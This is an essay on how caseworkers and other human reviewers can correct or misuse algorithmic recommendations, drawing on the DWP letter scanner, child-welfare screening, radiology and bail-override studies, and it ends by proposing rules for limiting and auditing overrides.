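DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a transparency record from November 2025, describes the second tool, which scans about 25,000 paper documents a day, including handwritten letters. The tool removes personal details and passes the text to BART, a language model from Facebook with about 406 million parameters. BART estimates whether the letter supports a statement about each of several themes, such as financial hardship, domestic abuse or suicide. Each day an analytics team checks a list of possibly vulnerable people and sends it to staff who can help them.

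DWP built the scanner from dummy letters and, before launch, tested the model on at least 15 invented documents for each theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. After launch, staff reviewed the model's output every day and adjusted its thresholds. Precision improved, according to the DWP record, which gives no figures. Reviewing the letters on the daily list would reveal false alarms but not the vulnerable people the model missed. To find them, DWP would have to read a random sample of the other letters.

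Neither tool decides anyone's benefit, and according to its record, the scanner has no influence on such decisions. This protects claimants from losing money because of a model's prediction about their mental health. It also means that a letter about a child in hospital may not stop a suspension that is already in progress. An office could prevent this with a rule that no suspension takes effect until someone has read all the claimant's letters and messages.

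The Independent reports that DWP does not tell claimants about the scanner. According to an internal assessment, the people whose letters the scanner reads "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Turn2us, a charity that helps people in financial difficulty, criticised the secrecy and the handling of sensitive data. Secrecy may also make the scanner less effective, since people who don't know that a letter could bring urgent help have less reason to write one.

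## Giving reviewers information the system did not have

A letter about a child in hospital prevents a wrongful suspension only if the caseworker deciding the case knows about it and can act on it. If she sees only the record and the model's recommendation, she can't pick out the 200 families any better than a second model could. If she continues payments to 5% of the 10,000 claimants on a hunch, she will help about ten of those families.

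### How recommendations affect reviewers

A recommendation can also change what the reviewer decides. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation that fits the results is that judges have less to fear from a mistake if an algorithm recommended it. A caseworker may have the same incentive to stop a payment when the system advises it, since she could point to that advice if stopping was a mistake but would bear the blame alone if she wrongly kept paying.

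Automation bias means following a recommendation despite available information that it is wrong. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, means ignoring a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, review research on both and note that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance.

Reviewers can also come to agree with a system more often as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned to trust a good tool or begun to check it less carefully. Patient mortality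 did not change, which is reassuring, but it is a crude measure of mistakes in individual cases.

When the tool found no embolism, the radiologists agreed 97% of the time, compared with 84% when it found one. The higher agreement may be entirely justified, since most of those scans were presumably clear. But an office can't assume that its reviewers will often contradict the system about routine-looking cases, such as those of the 200 families.

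### What a reviewer needs

A caseworker who is supposed to find those families needs:

- a way to contact the claimant or someone who knows her, such as a support worker or the child's school
- enough time to try more than once
- the authority to depart from the recommendation
- a place to write down why she did.

Reviewers need time for more than the phone calls. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. A call achieves little if the person handling it has no authority, as the woman found when she rang HMRC's helpline about her abandoned trip to Portugal. With the written reason, someone else can check the decision and the office can see what its records lack.

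Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, consider it impossible to turn every relevant fact into a model input in many of the social settings where people now use machine learning. They also prove that side information, which they call private information, can make it much harder for a machine to learn how to advise someone.

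In their model, the machine gives advice, the person chooses one of K actions, and both learn how well it turned out. This happens T times. The machine has N₁ possible rules for giving advice and the person has N₂ rules for responding. Regret is how far their total reward falls short of what the best pair of rules would have earned. If the two share all their information and know each other's rules, they can keep expected regret to

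√(2TK ln(N₁N₂)).

If the person has private information, regret in the worst case is at least

c√(TN₁),

where c is a constant. Suppose N₂ is 10 and N₁ rises from a thousand to a million. The first expression grows by about a third, while the second grows about 32-fold, because the machine may have to try its rules more or less one at a time. Real offices may be easier than the worst case. Still, the result is a reason to ask caseworkers what they found out instead of expecting the system to work it out from their decisions.

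### Mistaken scores in child-welfare screening

The best evidence that reviewers can correct a system comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. They have what the caller tells them and hundreds of items of administrative data about the family. In August 2016, the county added a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from the administrative data. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

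The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes received the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports in which workers had a choice.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. The investigations supported their choices, as the social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

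Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They overrode mistaken labels more often, but still investigated most of those families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still consult the original data, including the correct child-welfare history, and had time to do so. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. A worker who has always had a score might not read the files as well. The study was retrospective, so the researchers couldn't test these explanations separately.

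The glitch only partly matches the welfare example. Much of what the model lacked was in another system that workers could open, like a care allowance file in a different department. The study shows that people with a second source and the freedom to use it can catch errors in the first. The study's evidence is weaker for facts that no file records, although some of the workers' information probably came from the calls.

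### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

An experiment can separate the effect of extra information from the effect of a recommendation. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI model's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the model had.

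A patient's history can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on an X-ray is probably pus if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there was no cough.

The researchers compared the radiologists' probability estimates with a standard set by five experienced specialists. Access to patients' histories reduced the average gap between the estimates and the standard by 4.0%. Access to the AI predictions produced no significant average improvement, even though the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The specialists also had the histories, so the comparison may have favoured radiologists who had them. Even with that possible advantage, the gain was modest, perhaps because the history mattered for only some patients.

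The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the model's. This helped when the model was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the model was unsure. To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own information).

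Someone who correctly combines the AI's prediction with her own information gives each a weight of 1 (b = d = 1), and counts only what the prediction adds to what she already knows. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own information (b < d), which the paper calls automation neglect. They also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although they and the model had examined the same X-ray.

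A caseworker could make the second mistake with the suspension file. Suppose she first thinks a proposed suspension is as likely to be wrong as right. The file should raise the odds that it is right to 19 to 1, or 95%. The model's score comes from the same file, so it should not raise the odds further. If she counts it as separate evidence of equal strength, the odds become 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, or 99.7%, and there seems little reason to phone the family.

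Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people learn to combine the two sources properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a person who doesn't have its prediction. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment on how people use AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. Its reanalysis of the radiology data found suggestive evidence of two other patterns seen in the new experiment.

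The radiologists were assessing old cases and couldn't harm anyone, so they had no need to put some of the blame on an algorithm. This may explain why their automation neglect seems to contradict the bail judges' response to recommendations. A caseworker might privately doubt a score and still follow it to protect herself.

### Weighing a fact the model lacks

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, study a related mistake, which they call naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's and use the same weight every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't:

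final estimate = w × algorithm's estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate.

Suppose a caseworker always gives the model a weight of 0.7, and the model puts the chance that a suspension is right at 95%. She has just spoken to a mother at a hospital bedside and puts it at 10%. Her final estimate is

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10% = 69.5%,

so she may stop the payment despite having learned the one fact that should have prevented it. For the next claimant she has no new information, only a feeling that the chance is 75%. Her final estimate is 89%, when she would have done better to accept the model's 95%. She relies on the model too much in the first case and too little in the second.

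To correct this, she can start from the model's estimate and adjust it only because of facts that were not among the model's inputs. The mother's explanation justifies a large adjustment, but she shouldn't change the estimate because of a feeling about the file unless she has noticed an error in the file. She can follow this rule only if she knows what the inputs were, so the screen should list them in plain language.

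Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, consider getting people to think about information a model can't access. In a welfare office, the screen might ask, "What could have happened to this family that is not in the file?" This prompt is easy to add and could remind a caseworker to ask about illness, but it doesn't give her the missing information. If she can't reach the family, she may only become less sure about all 10,000 cases. An office should test whether its prompt improves decisions before relying on it.

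Warnings about unusual records are a different remedy. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested messages meant to help people use AI predictions when some cases lie outside the range of the training data. Warnings and endorsements together reduced the distance between participants' predictions and the best possible ones by 49%. But the 200 families' record is so common that it would never trigger such a warning. A message endorsing the model on typical records could also discourage a caseworker from calling the families.

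A system can also choose which parts of a long file to highlight for a reviewer. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) examines how to do this when the designer doesn't know what else the reviewer knows. If the reviewer interprets the highlights correctly, the best design for someone with no private information also gives the best worst-case result for someone who has some. The proof fails for a naive reviewer, and given how the radiologists behaved, a designer probably shouldn't assume that reviewers will interpret the highlights correctly.

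An office could combine these findings by having the caseworker contact the claimant and write down what she learns before she sees the recommendation. She would then see the recommendation beside a list of the model's inputs and adjust it for any facts missing from that list. None of these studies tested this sequence in a welfare office, but it addresses both double counting and constant weighting.

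### The case against overrides

Reviewers often don't improve on the system when they override it, although the argument so far assumes that they do. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges could override it. They did so in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

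A judge might override the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people. To allow for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They counted how many released defendants committed what the study calls misconduct, meaning they missed a court date or were arrested for a new offence. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done, so the researchers estimated those outcomes from judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk. This works because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

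The overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding it at random.

The better and worse judges used the algorithm's inputs similarly but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more emphasis on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct rates.

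This is strong evidence against letting every reviewer override an algorithm freely, but it applies less to a caseworker who telephones a family. The bail judges had the authority to override the algorithm but little opportunity to learn anything new, because they generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings usually lasted less than five minutes.

The study also counts only misconduct, the only outcome the law allowed these judges to consider. Suppose a judge released a woman who would lose her home if detained, and detained a slightly safer defendant with less to lose. The misconduct rate among defendants the judge released would rise, making the judge look less skilled. Angelova and colleagues found similar results across groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, so other goals probably don't explain the judges' overall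 performance. But those groups don't identify defendants with unusually high stakes.

Outside bail, Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and another study in which most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. A more favourable example is that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

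Overrides can be unfair even if they improve average accuracy. Albright found that judges varied in how closely they followed recommendations, and that lenient recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with the same risk score received lenient bail. Racial gaps don't always widen. In Allegheny County, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county adopted the tool.

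In a welfare office, the risk is that a claimant's chances depend on how well she tells her story. A parent who speaks confidently on the telephone may keep her payment, while another in the same situation loses it because she is embarrassed or struggles with English. Two caseworkers may also treat the same explanation differently. An automatic rule avoids both problems by treating the 200 families equally, but it gets all their cases wrong.

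### Limiting and auditing overrides

One answer to these objections is to allow an override only for a stated fact that the model did not have. The caseworker writes down the fact, how she learned it, and whether it makes the suspension wrong or makes a mistake more harmful. "Son admitted to hospital on Monday, according to his mother" qualifies, even if nobody had listed illness as a deciding fact, but "Seems honest" does not. If she finds an error in the record, she should correct it and run the model again.

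This rule should reduce arbitrary decisions, but it may also cause caseworkers to turn away people whose circumstances are hard to put into words. The table compares the rule with two alternatives for the group of 10,000. It uses the same units of harm as before, with 50 for wrongly suspending an affected family and 1 for any other wrongful suspension. Continuing a payment that should stop also counts as 1. The numbers of people caseworkers keep paying are made up.

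| What caseworkers can do | Affected families still paid | Other claimants still paid | Harm prevented, less new mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file and follow hunches | 10 | 490 | about 40 |
| Contact claimants and override for any reason | 140 | 490 | about 6,540 |
| Contact claimants and override only for stated new facts | 130 | 98 | about 6,410 |

Reviewing the whole group at the full rate of 0.5 per case costs 5,000. Contacting claimants is worth that cost under either rule, but reading identical files would hardly be worth doing even at a hundredth of it.

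The stricter rule eliminates most of the unjustified overrides but does slightly worse overall, because it misses ten more families. In this example, it is better only if no more than seven families lose their payments because of it. An office that adopts it should therefore avoid demanding proof on the spot. A caseworker who hears something worrying but can't yet confirm it could delay the suspension for two weeks and ask a colleague to follow up.

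The office also has to find out whether its overrides are any good. Ranking caseworkers to give the best ones more freedom takes a lot of data, and so does routing cases according to each person's strengths, as Gao and colleagues propose for teams with several decision-makers. Even with an average of about 600 cases per bail judge, Angelova and colleagues considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to identify good and bad performers reliably.

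Auditing overrides by reason may be more practical, because the office can pool cases from all its caseworkers. A separate team could check a random sample of overrides that cite illness, another of those that cite undelivered letters, and so on. If most of the stated illnesses are real, caseworkers should keep acting on them, but they need better guidance on any reason that is usually wrong. The team could also give the same case notes to two caseworkers to see whether they reach the same decision, and compare override rates for claimants who need an interpreter with those for everyone else.

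The audit has to include cases where the caseworker agreed with the system. If the office questions only overrides, agreeing becomes the safe choice, and caseworkers will learn to stop payments without calling anyone. More scrutiny does not necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct. So when a suspension goes ahead, the caseworker should have to record whom she tried to contact and what she asked.
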